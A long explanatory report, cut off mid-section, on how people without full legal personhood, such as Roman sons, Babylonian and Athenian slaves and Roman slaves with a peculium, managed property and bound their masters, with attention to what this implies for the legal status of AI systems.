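# How agents without legal personhood have controlled wealth and commerce, and what this implies for AI

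## Owning, controlling and binding others: the basic distinctions

Many legal systems have denied some people the right to own property, make contracts or go to court. Under many of those systems, the same people still ran farms, shops and banks, and took on debts that somebody else had to pay. Grown sons in the Roman Republic are a mild but clear example. A Roman father held power (*patria potestas*) over his children for as long as he lived. A son of forty-five could be elected consul, the highest annual office of the state, and command an army, yet own nothing, because whatever he earned or inherited belonged to his father.

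Roman jurists kept a son's public and private positions apart. In public business they treated a son under his father's power as if he were the head of a household. A son who became consul could preside, as magistrate, over the proceeding in which his father released him from that power, but he could not make his father begin it. A father who went insane kept his rights, and whatever his son acquired still went to him.

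Macmillan's *The Roman Family*, a textbook account, describes fathers as the sole owners in law, though adult children controlled property and money unofficially. According to *Paternal Power as to Property of Child* (2020), the Republic made sons only one legal concession, the peculium, a fund that the son managed and the father owned, on the same terms as a slave's. Sons gained actual ownership later and gradually. Sampaio (2011) credits Augustus, the first emperor, with a concession to soldiers who were still under their fathers' power. Higher officials later gained a similar right over what they earned in office, and further enactments reduced the father's claim to what his son received from outsiders.

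A consul without property looks impossible only on the assumption that legal capacities come as a set.

### Personhood as a bundle

A legal person is a human or a body, such as a company or state, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, including the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Lawyers mostly treat legal personhood as something an entity either has or lacks. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes most legal systems as drawing one line between subjects, who hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not, and traces that line to ancient Rome.

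In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki doubts both the strict division between persons and things and its supposed origin in the jurist Gaius's textbook. Gaius discussed slaves under both headings. Kurki attributes the strict division to much later European scholars, from the humanists of the sixteenth century to Savigny in the nineteenth. The emperor Justinian's Institutes, a sixth-century textbook, fit his reading. Their *Book I. Of Persons* begins by dividing all men into free and slaves, which places slaves within the law of persons.

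Kurki argues against a strict division between legal persons and nonpersons by citing cases that fit neither category well. Enslaved people in the American South before the Civil War could not make enforceable contracts, but courts could convict them of crimes, and they could appeal. An infant can own a house and sue over it through a representative, but cannot sign a lease. Outlaws in medieval England and Sweden lost their rights, but nobody could own them. Kurki also imagines a woman who may own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. It would be strange to call her a legal person, though she plainly has the capacity for rights, which many lawyers take as the test of legal personhood.

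His alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats personhood as a collection of separate capacities, which he calls incidents. Passive incidents, such as protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own, immunity from ownership by others, and standing in court, require nothing of the holder. Active incidents include the power to make contracts without a representative and responsibility for one's own crimes. A newborn has the passive incidents, while an adult of sound mind has both kinds. A legislature can grant or withhold incidents one by one, and someone who holds many of them may be a person for some purposes but not others. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) extend this idea using the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed with Edella Schlager that communities split property into separate rights, so that a villager may have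 the right to use a field but not to sell it. They argue that societies can likewise assign whatever combination of rights and responsibilities solves a given problem.

*Shaving Ockham*, Fasel's review of Kurki's earlier book on legal personhood, proposes that being a legal person is simply holding fundamental rights, meaning strong protections of basic interests that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. Infants have such rights, while slaves lacked them, whatever lesser protections they enjoyed, and most animals lack them now. The definition therefore handles the awkward cases without treating personhood as a bundle. As an account of who counts as a person, it seems at least as good as Kurki's, which has blurred edges by his own admission. It is less useful for economic history, because knowing that an enslaved man lacked fundamental rights doesn't tell us whether he could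 own a tool, appear in court or sign for a delivery, and those details determined what sort of business he could run.

Kurki's list is also incomplete, because it covers only legal capacities, while much of a manager's daily work depends on someone's permission.

### One bakery, four parties

When people say that a man "owns" a business, they usually mean four things. He has title, which is ownership that a court recognises. He has control, which is the practical power to decide what happens to the business. He has the benefit, meaning its income or use. He also has the power to bind, which is the power to make contracts or debts that the law enforces against someone. Here he binds himself, but the term matters more when one person can bind another.

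Title to a business, control of it, the benefit from it and the power to bind its owner can belong to four different people. For example, Anna has title to a bakery she inherited, but she lives in another city and has not visited for years. Boris runs the bakery, sets the prices and hires the staff, so he has control. Anna holds the bakery in trust (an arrangement in which one person has title and must use the property for another's benefit), and her nephew Carl has the benefit because the profits go to him. Dina, who works at the counter, has the power to bind Anna, because Anna has told the miller that Dina may order flour on Anna's account. When Dina orders forty sacks on credit, Anna owes the price.

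If a new law barred Boris from owning, contracting or suing, he could still unlock the door and set the prices. Dina would also be just as useful without legal capacities of her own, because the miller's claim is against Anna. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, points to an extreme case, the software that investment banks use to trade shares. It trades too fast for anyone to check most trades and has no rights, yet each trade binds the bank.

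Lawyers have long distinguished owning property from controlling it. In Rome, a husband owned the land that came to him as dowry, but a statute stopped him from selling it without his wife's consent. A lender who held a pledge could sell it under the loan agreement, although the borrower still owned it. A modern teenager with savings is in nearly the opposite position to a Roman son, who could manage property that his father owned. Kurki notes that the money is hers and her father's creditors cannot reach it, but her father, as guardian, can usually still limit what she does with it. Ownership and control are also split in large companies. *Corporations* recalls the complaint of Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, two well-known critics of big business, that this split had left companies with "power without property".

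Boris has no security. Anna can dismiss him or sell the bakery at any time, and he cannot complain to a court. If she goes bankrupt, her creditors take the ovens he saved up to buy. Kurki separates two questions that are easy to confuse: how far the assets an agent manages are protected from the owner's debts, and whether somebody can overrule the agent's decisions. A manager may make every decision for years while working with assets that the owner's creditors can seize, and an owner who never interferes in a single sale may still be able to end the arrangement at will. For this reason, Kurki denies that a slave becomes a legal person by being put in charge of the owner's company.

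That is a weakness, but how serious it is depends on how easily Anna could manage without Boris. If only he knows which customers pay late and what the miller will accept for flour in a bad year, dismissing him would cost her money.

### What the owner cannot see

In law and economics, Anna is a principal, someone on whose behalf another person acts and who may be bound by what that person does. Boris is her agent. He knows more about the bakery than she does, and he may want different things, such as shorter hours, a job for his cousin or some of the takings. Economists call this combination the principal-agent problem.

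In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes the difficulty as one of promises whose fulfilment nobody can observe. An employee agrees to work hard or not to steal stock, but the employer sees only an outcome that also depends on many other things. The parties then have to tie the bargain to something they can observe. The employer pays a salesman a commission on sales, because skill and effort cannot be observed, or treats a loss of stock above a fixed amount as evidence of theft.

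Such substitutes work in part. Suppose that extra care at the ovens takes effort that Boris values at 5 coins a month and brings in 20 coins more profit. On a fixed wage he gains nothing from the extra care. On a commission he comes out ahead if his share of the extra profit is more than a quarter, or 5 coins. But he keeps the whole of any coin he hides and only his share of any coin he reports, so any commission short of the entire profit leaves him a reason to under-report. If Anna punishes him for every large loss of flour, she will sometimes punish him for losses caused by mice.

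Taking away Boris's legal rights doesn't narrow this gap in knowledge. It changes Anna's remedies, but none of them lets her see the accounts as he does. Suing him is pointless if he can own nothing, though she can still dismiss him. Slave owners could also use harsher means or promise manumission, the legal act of freeing a slave.

### Why the miller wants someone to sue

Suppose next that Boris, rather than Dina, asks the miller for flour on credit in his own name. The miller will hesitate. Schelling notes that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right is useful because someone who can be taken to court can make a promise that others will believe, and so can borrow, sign contracts and deal with people who stand to lose if things go wrong. When someone can't make such a promise, both sides may suffer. In Schelling's extreme case, a kidnapper would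 like to let his prisoner go and the prisoner would gladly swear silence, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

Boris has the same problem as the prisoner. Even if he honestly intends to pay in thirty days, the miller cannot hold him to it. This also hurts Anna, because the bakery does worse if it must pay cash for every sack.

Boris can get round this by paying cash or by building up trust in small steps. Schelling illustrates the second method with two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they divide the gift into many small payments, each risks only a small sum at a time and can stop as soon as the other defaults. The miller can likewise keep Boris's debts small by giving him one sack of flour on credit this week and two the next, as long as Boris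 has more to gain from future flour than from running off with what he owes.

The miller can also look for a thing to seize. Leibo and colleagues give the example of maritime law, which lets a claimant have a ship arrested and sue the ship itself. If the owners, who may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, do not appear, the court can order the ship sold to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues read this as giving the ship a kind of personhood so that there is always a defendant within reach. Alexander and colleagues disagree, arguing that the court is asserting authority over absent or unknown owners, and that the ship has no more rights than the wine did in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Alexander and colleagues seem to be right about the doctrine, though the creditor is paid from the sale on either reading.

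The most far-reaching solution is for Anna to be liable for Boris's debts. The miller can then rely on her wealth and largely ignore Boris's legal standing. The Roman rules on the peculium were an elaborate arrangement of this type. This solution also exposes Anna to the most risk, because she must pay for the dealings of someone who knows more about the business than she does.

Incapacity sometimes protects people. Schelling observes that the secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, which frustrates those who want to sell their votes but protects those who fear coercion. Similarly, a bully gains little by forcing someone to sign a promissory note that no court will enforce.

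### The question, and a limit on the comparison

The bakery example gives reasons to think that a lack of legal rights keeps an agent from gathering economic power, and reasons to think it doesn't. An agent without rights can lose everything he holds whenever someone else chooses, and he has no credit of his own. But an owner who wants the business to grow has a motive to lend him her credit, and the more he runs, the less she can check. To learn which of these pressures was stronger, and by how much, we have to look at the record of actual regimes, from Babylonia to the American South. The answer also matters for software, because AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on them, as Alexander and colleagues report.

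Enslaved people were human beings, and slavery wronged them. This report compares what the law allowed them to do with what it allowed a consul's son, a company or a trading program to do, and the comparison implies nothing about their moral worth. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could come to matter morally in its own right. Kurki separates that dispute from the commercial question, arguing that a business partner needs to be able to rely on what an AI system will do after signing a contract, whether or not the system feels anything.

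## Babylonia and Athens: slaves who ran farms, workshops and banks

Babylonian scribes wrote contracts and court rulings on clay. Scholars have published some 16,000 of their legal tablets from the sixth and fifth centuries BC, according to *Neo-Babylonian Trial Records* (Holtz 2014). Slaves appear in the tablets as lenders, tenants, taxpayers and litigants, as well as goods for sale. Much of the evidence comes from the archives of two business families. The Egibi of Babylon first shipped food from the countryside into the city and later moved into tax farming and estate management. About a century later, the Murashu of Nippur lent money to landholders who owed military service for their land.

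An owner could let a slave find his own work in return for a regular payment, the *mandattu*. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *BARDA and BARDA-DĀRI*, an article on slavery in the Persian empire, puts the average payment at 12 shekels of silver a year (about 100 grams) and the price of a slave at 60 to 90 shekels, so an owner recovered the price in five to seven and a half years. But a hired labourer also earned about 12 shekels a year, so the slave had to earn a labourer's whole wage before he could keep anything for himself. The arrangement suited slaves who knew a craft or had capital to trade with.

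A fixed payment also removes one difficulty in the bakery example, where Boris gains by hiding part of the takings. A slave who owes 12 shekels however much he earns has no reason to hide any earnings above that, and his owner has no need to check the accounts. In exchange, the owner gives up the extra profit from a good year, at least until he raises the rate.

Scribes also used the word mandattu for compensation. On a tablet summarised by NaBuCCo, an online catalogue of Babylonian texts, a man borrowed 30 shekels and pledged his slave, whose work replaced interest. If the slave went elsewhere, the borrower owed the lender a mandattu of 3 litres of barley a day. That is about 1,100 litres a year, worth about 6 shekels at Encyclopaedia Iranica's price of 180 litres to the shekel. Interest on the loan at the usual Babylonian rate of 20 per cent would also have been 6 shekels a year.

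A record of mandattu could also help to keep people enslaved. In about 560 BC a freedwoman called Lā-tubāšinni claimed five of her children in court, saying she had borne them after she was freed. Her opponent produced a contract and a note about the "slave-wage" of two of the sons. The judges awarded him four of the children (the fifth had probably died) and left her with only one other son, Ardiya, born after she was freed.

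### Nergal-rēṣūa and the boatman

Nergal-rēṣūa was a slave of Iddin-Marduk, a merchant whose records survive with those of the Egibi. Iddin-Marduk loaded 480 kur of dates, about 86,000 litres, onto a boatman's boats and sent a note of the quantity. In Babylon, Nergal-rēṣūa checked the cargo against the note and found it about 47 kur short. He sued, and the boatman denied taking anything. A written agreement then settled about 7 kur of the loss. In March 545 BC, Nergal-rēṣūa brought the boatman before the royal judges over the rest. The judges read the note and the agreement and questioned the boatman, who confessed. They ordered him to make good the other 40 kur.

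At a shekel per kur, the cargo was worth as much as five to eight slaves. Holtz concludes from the case that slaves and free people had equal standing as litigants. The case is good evidence that a slave could sue a free man and win, but weaker evidence that a slave could defend his own property, because the dates belonged to Nergal-rēṣūa's master, as Nergal-rēṣūa told the judges at the start. Iddin-Marduk's note was also a check on Nergal-rēṣūa, who could not easily have taken dates himself and blamed the boatman for a larger loss without facing the boatman in court.

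Other tablets name Nergal-rēṣūa as the creditor. According to NaBuCCo, a royal harbour official owed him 80 kur of barley and had to pay for its transport to Babylon. Another debtor owed him silver and more than 13,000 bundles of onions. The tablet recording this debt (NaBuCCo's *Tablet Rm 689*) also cancelled a debt of 4 minas, or 240 shekels, to Iddin-Marduk. A third man owed him 11 kur of dates and, according to NaBuCCo, had a separate debt to Nergal-rēṣūa and his master together. The separate debt suggests that master and slave shared some deals and kept others apart, but a creditor's name on a tablet doesn't show whose money it was or who benefited.

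### Rībat of Nippur

The record is fuller for Rībat, who worked for the Murashu from about 430 to 415 BC. The historians King and Pirngruber list more than fifty tablets recording his business. He leased fields, water rights and fishing grounds, some of them from the head of the family that owned him. One tablet records a debt to him of 100 kur of dates and 100 kur of barley. In a single year he rented out 991 sheep and goats to four herdsmen, two of whom were his own slaves. He also had authority over other workers. Under a contract to till his master's land, a worker who defaulted faced 100 blows, the shearing of his beard and confinement under Rībat's supervision.

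Rībat also held and farmed a fifth of a plot of "bow land", which the crown granted in exchange for an archer's service. Gordin and Zadok (2016), in *The Illil-mukīn-apli Dossier*, translate four receipts for his payments of the king's tax on it, ranging from 10 to 24 shekels. They think the original holder had most likely pledged his share because he owed Rībat money. One receipt calls Rībat the slave of Rēmūt-Ninurta, of the Murashu family. Another records that Rībat's own slave delivered the silver.

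King and Pirngruber find that Rībat occasionally acted on direct orders but more often pursued business on the edges of the firm's main activity. In their map of the connections between people in over 700 Murashu texts, he links many outsiders to the firm but does not belong to his masters' inner circle. He ranked fifth on betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain linking two other people, though he had only 14 per cent of the top score, which belonged to the head of the firm. He ranked forty-first on eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to ties with well-connected people.

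A slave in that position probably knew much that his masters did not. But the tablets come from the Murashu family's archive, so the family had his paperwork, and he was more closely supervised than the list of deals suggests.

His exact status is also somewhat uncertain. The word for it, *ardu*, could mean a slave or a subordinate more generally. NaBuCCo's *Murašû* translates it as "employee" in the case of Enlil-supê-muhur, a former Murashu bailiff who later worked for a Persian prince and eventually came to hold the firm's archive.

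### Where a slave's authority ran out

People who relied on a slave's word took a risk. In 531 BC a slave named Mušēzib-Bēl, apparently acting for his master, a palace official, ordered a marriage contract between a slave woman and the son of another official. The groom's father objected. The scribe and a witness, who was the scribe's father, then had to provide testimony about Mušēzib-Bēl's role or pay half a talent of silver, the price of twenty to thirty slaves. Three days later, the court annulled the marriage.

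The courts enforced slavery too. NaBuCCo summarises the case of Barīki-ilāni, who tried to prove that he was free. He eventually admitted to the judges that one of the Egibi had bought him, and they returned him to slavery.

Even so, Babylonian slaves could lend, lease, sue and hold other slaves in their own names. On one tablet in NaBuCCo, a debtor pledges two plots of land to a slave. Athenian law was much more restrictive. An owner normally brought and answered lawsuits on his slave's behalf, and courts generally accepted a slave's evidence only if given under torture.

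### Living apart in Athens

Some Athenian slaves lived away from their owners and paid them a fixed sum, the *apophora*. In *Against Timarchus*, the orator Aeschines mentions nine or ten slave leatherworkers who each paid their owner two obols (a third of a drachma) a day, while their foreman paid three obols. Demosthenes refers to "those living apart" as possible crews for the fleet, though historians disagree about whether he meant slaves or freedmen.

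Such slaves could run up large debts. In *Against Athenogenes*, a speech by Hyperides, Epicrates paid 40 minae for Midas, a slave who ran a perfume shop, and Midas's two sons. (A mina was 100 drachmas, and 60 minae made a talent.) He also agreed to take on the shop's debts, which he understood to be small. They came to about five talents, more than seven times what he had paid, and the creditors wanted the money from him as the new owner. Epicrates accused the seller, Athenogenes, of having known about the debts. If Athenogenes did not know, his slave had borrowed a fortune without his noticing.

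### The bank of Pasion and Phormion

Pasion was the slave of two Athenian bankers, Archestratos and Antisthenes. According to the Foundation of the Hellenic World, they freed him and put him in charge of the bank, and he later became its owner and an Athenian citizen. He bought a slave, Phormion, then freed him and made him the bank's treasurer. Shortly before he died in 370/69 BC, Pasion leased the bank to Phormion for eight years.

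We know the terms because Pasion's elder son, Apollodorus, later sued Phormion, claiming that he had kept capital belonging to the bank. Apollodorus lost, then prosecuted Stephanus, one of Phormion's witnesses. Speeches from both sides survive among the works of Demosthenes. The rent given in *Against Stephanus*, available in English on Perseus, is two talents and forty minae (16,000 drachmas) a year, on top of running costs. A labourer paid a drachma a day would take about 44 years to earn that much. The lease also barred Phormion from banking on his own account without the consent of Pasion's sons, presumably because Pasion feared that depositors would follow the man they dealt with.

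According to a translator's note in Demosthenes's *For Phormio* (1936), the rent was 100 minae for the bank and 60 for a shield factory that went with it. Each of Pasion's two sons received half the rent, or ten talents and forty minae over the eight years.

The lease recorded that Pasion owed the bank eleven talents. *For Phormio* explains that Pasion had lent out some of the depositors' money on the security of land and buildings. Phormion was free but not yet a citizen, so he could not have enforced those loans. Pasion therefore kept them and owed the bank the same amount. In this respect, a free banker in Athens was worse off than the Babylonian slave who took two plots of land as security.

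Pasion's will gave his widow, Archippe, in marriage to Phormion, with a dowry of three talents and 4,000 drachmas. Phormion also became guardian of the younger son, Pasicles. The marriage gave Phormion a stake in the family whose bank he was running.

Phormion was already a freedman when he signed the lease, married Archippe and became a guardian, and he gained citizenship about ten years after Pasion's death. Pasion, too, took charge of the bank only after he was freed. Their careers show how far a slave's training could take him after manumission, but they are much weaker evidence of what either man controlled while enslaved.

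### Cohen's case, and the trouble with speeches

In *Athenian Economy and Society* (1992), the historian Edward Cohen argues that slaves had real independence in Athenian banking. In his account, free citizens disliked working under someone else, so bankers trained slaves within their own households and left much of the business to them. He treats marriages like Archippe's as a way of keeping the household and the bank together. *For Phormio* names other bankers who arranged for their wives to marry former slaves.

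Cohen also cites evidence about people who may still have been slaves. A speech in the Demosthenic collection describes Lampis, a ship's captain who lent 1,000 drachmas and gave evidence before an arbitrator, as another man's slave. Cohen infers that the courts for maritime trade heard slaves as they heard anyone else. Sceptics reply that Lampis may have been a freedman, since Athenian speakers used the word "slave" loosely and often as an insult. Apollodorus called Phormion, a former slave, a barbarian, although Apollodorus's own father had also been a slave.

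Court speeches are a risky source in general, because they were written to win cases. Apollodorus asked the jury who would pay so much for "the counter, the site, and the books", as though the whole rent were for the bank, when more than a third of it was for the factory. The documents quoted in the speeches are not always genuine either, and a translator's note in Perseus calls the text of the lease "very probably spurious". The amount of the rent is more reliable than the lease's wording, because both sides' speeches give the same total.

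Cohen's best evidence that slaves leased banks may be a passing remark in *For Phormio*. When Phormion's lease ended, Pasion's sons leased the bank to four men, Xeno, Euphraeus, Euphro and Callistratus, for 100 minae a year. *For Phormio* uses this to argue that Phormion had stolen nothing, since the new lessees also received no private capital from the family, only the deposits and the right to the profits on them. The speaker adds that the brothers were so pleased with the four men that they freed them. Cohen takes this to mean that the men were still slaves when they leased the bank. The speaker does not say so outright, and he wanted the jury to believe that the brothers had been content with the arrangement. But he had nothing obvious to gain by inventing the men's slavery, and Apollodorus, one of the brothers who had leased them the bank, was in court to contradict him.

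## Rome: the slave's fund and the master's liability

Epicrates, the Athenian who bought the slave manager of a perfume shop, faced creditors demanding five talents he had never borrowed. Roman lawyers worked out in detail when an owner in his position had to pay, and how much. By about AD 161, when the jurist Gaius wrote his textbook, the law offered creditors six remedies against a master whose slave had borrowed money or bought goods on credit. Three made him pay the whole debt, and the other three limited what he owed.

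Gaius covers all six in a few paragraphs of *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. The jurists' longer arguments survive in the Digest, a collection of excerpts from their writings that Justinian issued in the sixth century. Scott (1932) translated it into English in *The Digest or Pandects*.

Under the older civil law, a slave could make his master richer but could not put him in debt. If a slave sold oil on credit, his master could sue the buyer for the price, but if the slave bought oil on credit, the seller could sue nobody. The legal historian Richard Gamauf gives the reasons in a chapter of Schermaier (2023), *The Position of Roman Slaves*. The civil law did not treat an agreement with a slave as a binding contract, nobody could sue a slave, and a slave had no property of his own from which to pay. The seller could not sue the master either, because the master had made no agreement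 with him. Gamauf points out that this also hurt masters, who had to appear in person to get credit, however able their slaves were.

The praetors, the magistrates in charge of the civil courts, changed this without changing the slave's status. A Roman lawsuit ran on a formula, a short written instruction from the praetor to the judge. In Gaius's basic pattern, the judge must order the defendant to pay ten thousand sesterces if the claimant proves the debt, and otherwise absolve him. To make a master liable, the praetor changed the wording. When a slave had bought something, the seller sued on an ordinary contract of sale. As Gamauf describes it, the praetor named the slave as the buyer in the formula, told the judge to treat him as if he were free, and then ordered the master to pay. The praetor could also write a maximum into the order.

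### What the slave held

Two of the three limited remedies depended on the slave's peculium, a fund that belonged to his master, just as a son's peculium belonged to his father. The jurist Tubero, writing in the late first century BC, defined it as what a slave keeps, with his master's permission, separate from the master's accounts, minus whatever he owes the master. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, thought the word originally meant a small sum, but said the fund could include land, goods, money owed by customers, and other slaves, who might have funds of their own.

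To create a peculium, the master had to do something real. The jurist Pomponius looked to the separate account that the master kept, not to the slave's own books. A master also could not enlarge the fund by pretending in his accounts to owe the slave money. According to another jurist, Paulus, property that the master meant for the fund joined it only when he handed it over or, if the slave already had it, treated it as handed over. But the master did not have to make a formal grant or know every detail. Ulpian was satisfied if the master had not taken the fund away. According to Aubert (2009), in *Productive Investments in Agriculture*, Pomponius even included gains that the master had not heard of but would have allowed. The fund excluded stolen goods and anything else that the slave hid from a master who would have objected.

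A slave with a peculium could dispose of its assets on his own authority only if he also had free administration of it (*libera administratio*). Ulpian required the master to grant this expressly. Even then, the slave could not give the assets away because, as Gamauf puts it, a slave was only supposed to improve his master's position.

In the terms of the bakery example, the master had title and the slave had control, but it is less clear who had the benefit. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014) write in *Incomplete Organizations* that a slave could not use the assets for himself and that they reverted to the master when the slave died. Gamauf thinks masters usually did let slaves spend some of the money on themselves, and that the jurists didn't mention this because it raised no legal question unless a creditor lost by it. Hansmann and colleagues also report that a master would sometimes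 promise to free the slave once the fund had grown by a set amount. This gave the slave a reason to show his master the profits instead of hiding them.

A peculium was much easier to end than to start, and the slave who had built it up had no say in ending it. Paulus says that a slave's holdings stopped being peculium as soon as the master showed that he no longer wanted them to be. Papirius Fronto, a second-century jurist whom Aubert quotes, compared the fund to a human being because it was born, grew, shrank, and died when the master took it away.

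The slave's creditors had some protection. In Scott's translation, Ulpian explains that the praetor treated anything the master had removed in bad faith as still part of the fund. A master acted in bad faith if he took the fund away to defeat creditors, moved it elsewhere because he expected a lawsuit, or let the slave ruin the business at their expense. Paying one of the slave's other creditors was not fraud, even if it left nothing for the rest. The rule also did not cover honest withdrawals. A master could take out half the capital in a good year and leave later creditors with a smaller fund, so a lender could not know when making a loan how much the fund would hold at the time of judgment.

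### When the master owed everything

The simplest remedy was the action *quod iussu*, "on the master's order". A master who had authorised the slave's transaction owed the full amount because, according to Gaius, the other party was relying more on the master's credit than on the slave's. The master had to address the order to the other party. Telling the slave to buy something was not enough, as Aubert explains in discussing a case about oxen.

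An order covered a particular dealing, but a business needs somebody who can make many small contracts without asking. Under the *actio exercitoria*, whoever took a ship's profits, whether as owner or lessee, was liable in full for the contracts that its captain made on its account. Ulpian defends the rule by pointing out that people often have to supply a ship without knowing whether the captain is a slave or what sort of man he is. Unlike a shopkeeper's customers, they have neither the time nor the place to make enquiries.

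The same worry led the jurists to hold shipowners liable even for captains they had not chosen. In Scott's translation, Ulpian writes that a substitute appointed by the captain bound the owner, even if the owner had forbidden the appointment. But the owner was liable only for contracts within the captain's assigned job. An owner who had appointed a captain to carry vegetables or hemp was not liable if the captain took on marble. An ordinary sailor could not bind the owner by contract.

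Lenders had to take some care as well. According to the jurist Africanus, a man who lent a captain money for repairs had to know that the ship needed them, and he could not lend far more than they would cost. He also should not lend money for a sail on an island where nobody sold sails. But he did not have to prove that the captain spent the money on the ship. If the captain borrowed money intending to make repairs and later pocketed it, Ofilius, a jurist of Julius Caesar's time, put the loss on the owner because he had chosen such a man.

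The *actio institoria* applied the same principle on land. It made a principal who put a manager in charge of a business liable in full for debts the manager took on in running it. The manager could be the principal's slave, someone else's slave or a free person, of either sex and any age. Gaius says that many people put boys and girls in charge of shops. Ulpian bases the rule on fairness, since someone who gains from a manager's contracts should also answer for them. Dina, who could order flour on Anna's account, would have been in roughly the manager's position.

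A principal could limit his liability by posting a notice that restricted dealings with his manager. Ulpian wanted it in front of the shop, in clear letters that a person standing on the ground could read, and in Greek or Latin according to the place. A customer could not avoid the restriction by claiming that he was unable to read. But if rain washed the notice away or somebody took it down, the principal was liable again, even if his own manager had removed it to deceive the customer. A principal who kept changing which customers were allowed to deal with the manager could not rely on the prohibitions.

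These details put most of the risk of bad information on the master. He knew what he had told the manager to do and a stranger did not, so the master had to publish the limits on the manager's authority.

### When his liability had a limit

Many slaves traded without an order or an appointment. Their creditors' main remedy was the action *de peculio*, which made the master liable up to the value of the fund. According to Gamauf, the claimant had to prove a dealing with a slave in the defendant's power, a debt that would have been valid if the slave had been free, and enough in the fund at the time of judgment to pay it. He did not have to show that the master knew of the dealing. The master was liable even if he had forbidden people to deal with the slave, although a notice of that sort would have protected him from the *actio institoria*. Gaius mentions that the action applied to enslaved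 women, especially seamstresses and weavers.

Before any other creditor was paid, the master subtracted from the fund what the slave owed him. Ulpian justifies this with the legal fiction that the master had already collected from his slave before the other creditors could. The master could also subtract what the slave owed to other members of the household, such as the master's children or other slaves, but not what he owed to the under-slaves in his own fund. The other creditors then collected in the order in which they won judgment, until the fund ran out. A creditor who was not paid in full could sue again for the rest if the fund later grew.

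Creditors relied on the fund's value but could not see it. Aubert notes that working it out took an independent audit of both the slave's accounts and the master's. A supplier could count the jars in the shop, but he could not tell how much the slave owed within his master's household.

The *actio tributoria* removed the master's priority over other creditors when a slave traded with all or part of his peculium and the master knew about it. If the business could not pay everyone, its capital and profits were divided among all the creditors, including the master, in proportion to what each was owed. The praetor let the master carry out the division, and a creditor who complained that he had received less than his share could bring the action.

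Lastly, the action *de in rem verso* made the master fully liable for whatever the slave had spent for the master's benefit, even if the peculium was empty and the master had never agreed to the loan. Gaius's examples include paying the master's creditors, repairing his house when it was about to fall down, buying grain for his other slaves, and buying him land. Without this rule, the master could have kept the benefit of borrowed money and left the lender unpaid. Strictly, this was part of the same action as *de peculio*. The judge first looked for a benefit to the master, and valued the fund only if that benefit did not cover the debt.

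A separate rule applied to wrongs. If a slave stole or did damage, his master could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. Gaius says it would be unfair for the master to lose more than the slave himself.

### A shop with 150,000 sesterces of debts

An invented case shows how much the choice of remedy mattered. A slave's peculium is worth 100,000 sesterces, all of it stock in his shop. He owes 20,000 to his master, 60,000 to wholesaler A and 70,000 to lender B, and all three debts arose from the shop. The debts total 150,000, so the fund is 50,000 short.

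Under *de peculio*, the master first deducts his 20,000, which leaves 80,000. If A wins judgment first, A receives 60,000 in full and B receives the remaining 20,000. If B wins first, B receives 70,000 and A only 10,000. In an excerpt that Scott translates, Gaius says explicitly that the date of judgment decides the order, so a creditor who filed first but whose case dragged on could be paid after one who filed later. According to Ulpian, if the master has actually taken his 20,000 out of the fund, he may not deduct it again when the next creditor sues, but if he has left it in, he may. B therefore receives the same 20,000 in either case if A has been paid first.

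Suppose the master knew about the shop and the creditors use the *actio tributoria*. There are 100,000 sesterces to pay debts of 150,000, so everyone gets two thirds of what he is owed: 40,000 for A, 46,667 for B and 13,333 for the master. B would prefer this to coming second under *de peculio*, but A would not if he expected to win judgment first.

If the master had appointed the slave to run the shop, and both debts fell within that job, the master would owe A and B the full 130,000 under the *actio institoria*. Even after selling all the stock, he would have to pay 30,000 from his other property.

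In the last variation, B can prove that the slave spent 30,000 of B's loan on propping up the master's house. The master never appointed the slave, and A has again won judgment first. Gaius works through a similar case, in which a slave borrows 10,000, pays 5,000 of it to his master's creditor and spends the rest elsewhere. By his method, the judge awards B the 30,000 outright, and the other 40,000 only up to what is left in the fund. The fund has 20,000 left, so B recovers 50,000.

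Ulpian would have reached the same total another way. In the Digest's chapter on benefits to the master, he counts only spending that exceeds what the slave already owed his master. Here the first 20,000 cancels the slave's debt, so the master has gained only 10,000. But because the slave now owes him nothing, the master has nothing to deduct from the fund, which still holds 40,000 for B after A's 60,000.

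| Remedy | A receives (owed 60,000) | B receives (owed 70,000) | Master's position against the stock of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De peculio*, A wins judgment first | 60,000 | 20,000 | keeps 20,000 |
| *De peculio*, B wins judgment first | 10,000 | 70,000 | keeps 20,000 |
| *Tributoria* | 40,000 | 46,667 | keeps 13,333 |
| *Institoria* | 60,000 | 70,000 | pays 30,000 more than the stock is worth |
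| *De peculio* with *in rem verso*, A first | 60,000 | 50,000 | pays 10,000 more, but has a repaired house |

Gaius writes that nobody who could recover everything by a full-liability action would be foolish enough to take the trouble to prove what was in the fund. He advises a creditor who could show a benefit to the master to claim on that basis instead of sharing in the distribution. B would get 50,000 that way instead of 46,667. Gaius also warns that a slave might trade with only a quarter of his fund, in which case the *actio tributoria* reached only that quarter. If just 25,000 of the 100,000 were shop stock, a proportional division would give B 11,667, less than B would get by coming second under *de peculio*.

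In the master's column, knowing about the shop costs him 6,667 sesterces, and appointing the slave to run it costs him far more. A master who cared only about this one insolvency would have done best to ignore the shop. But that would have made it harder for the shop to buy on credit, because a wholesaler who could sue the master for the whole debt had less reason to refuse a large order. Gamauf sees the system as a balance of this kind, in which a master's risk rose with his involvement, and he stresses that a master who stayed away knew the most he could lose.

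### Which remedies came first

Historians disagree about the order in which the praetors created these actions. One piece of evidence is a case that Alfenus, consul in 39 BC, recorded from his teacher, Servius. A landowner leased a farm to his own slave and gave him oxen. The oxen were unsuitable, so the owner told the slave to sell them and buy others with the money. The slave sold them, bought new ones on credit, never paid for them and went bankrupt. The seller sued the owner, who still had the new oxen.

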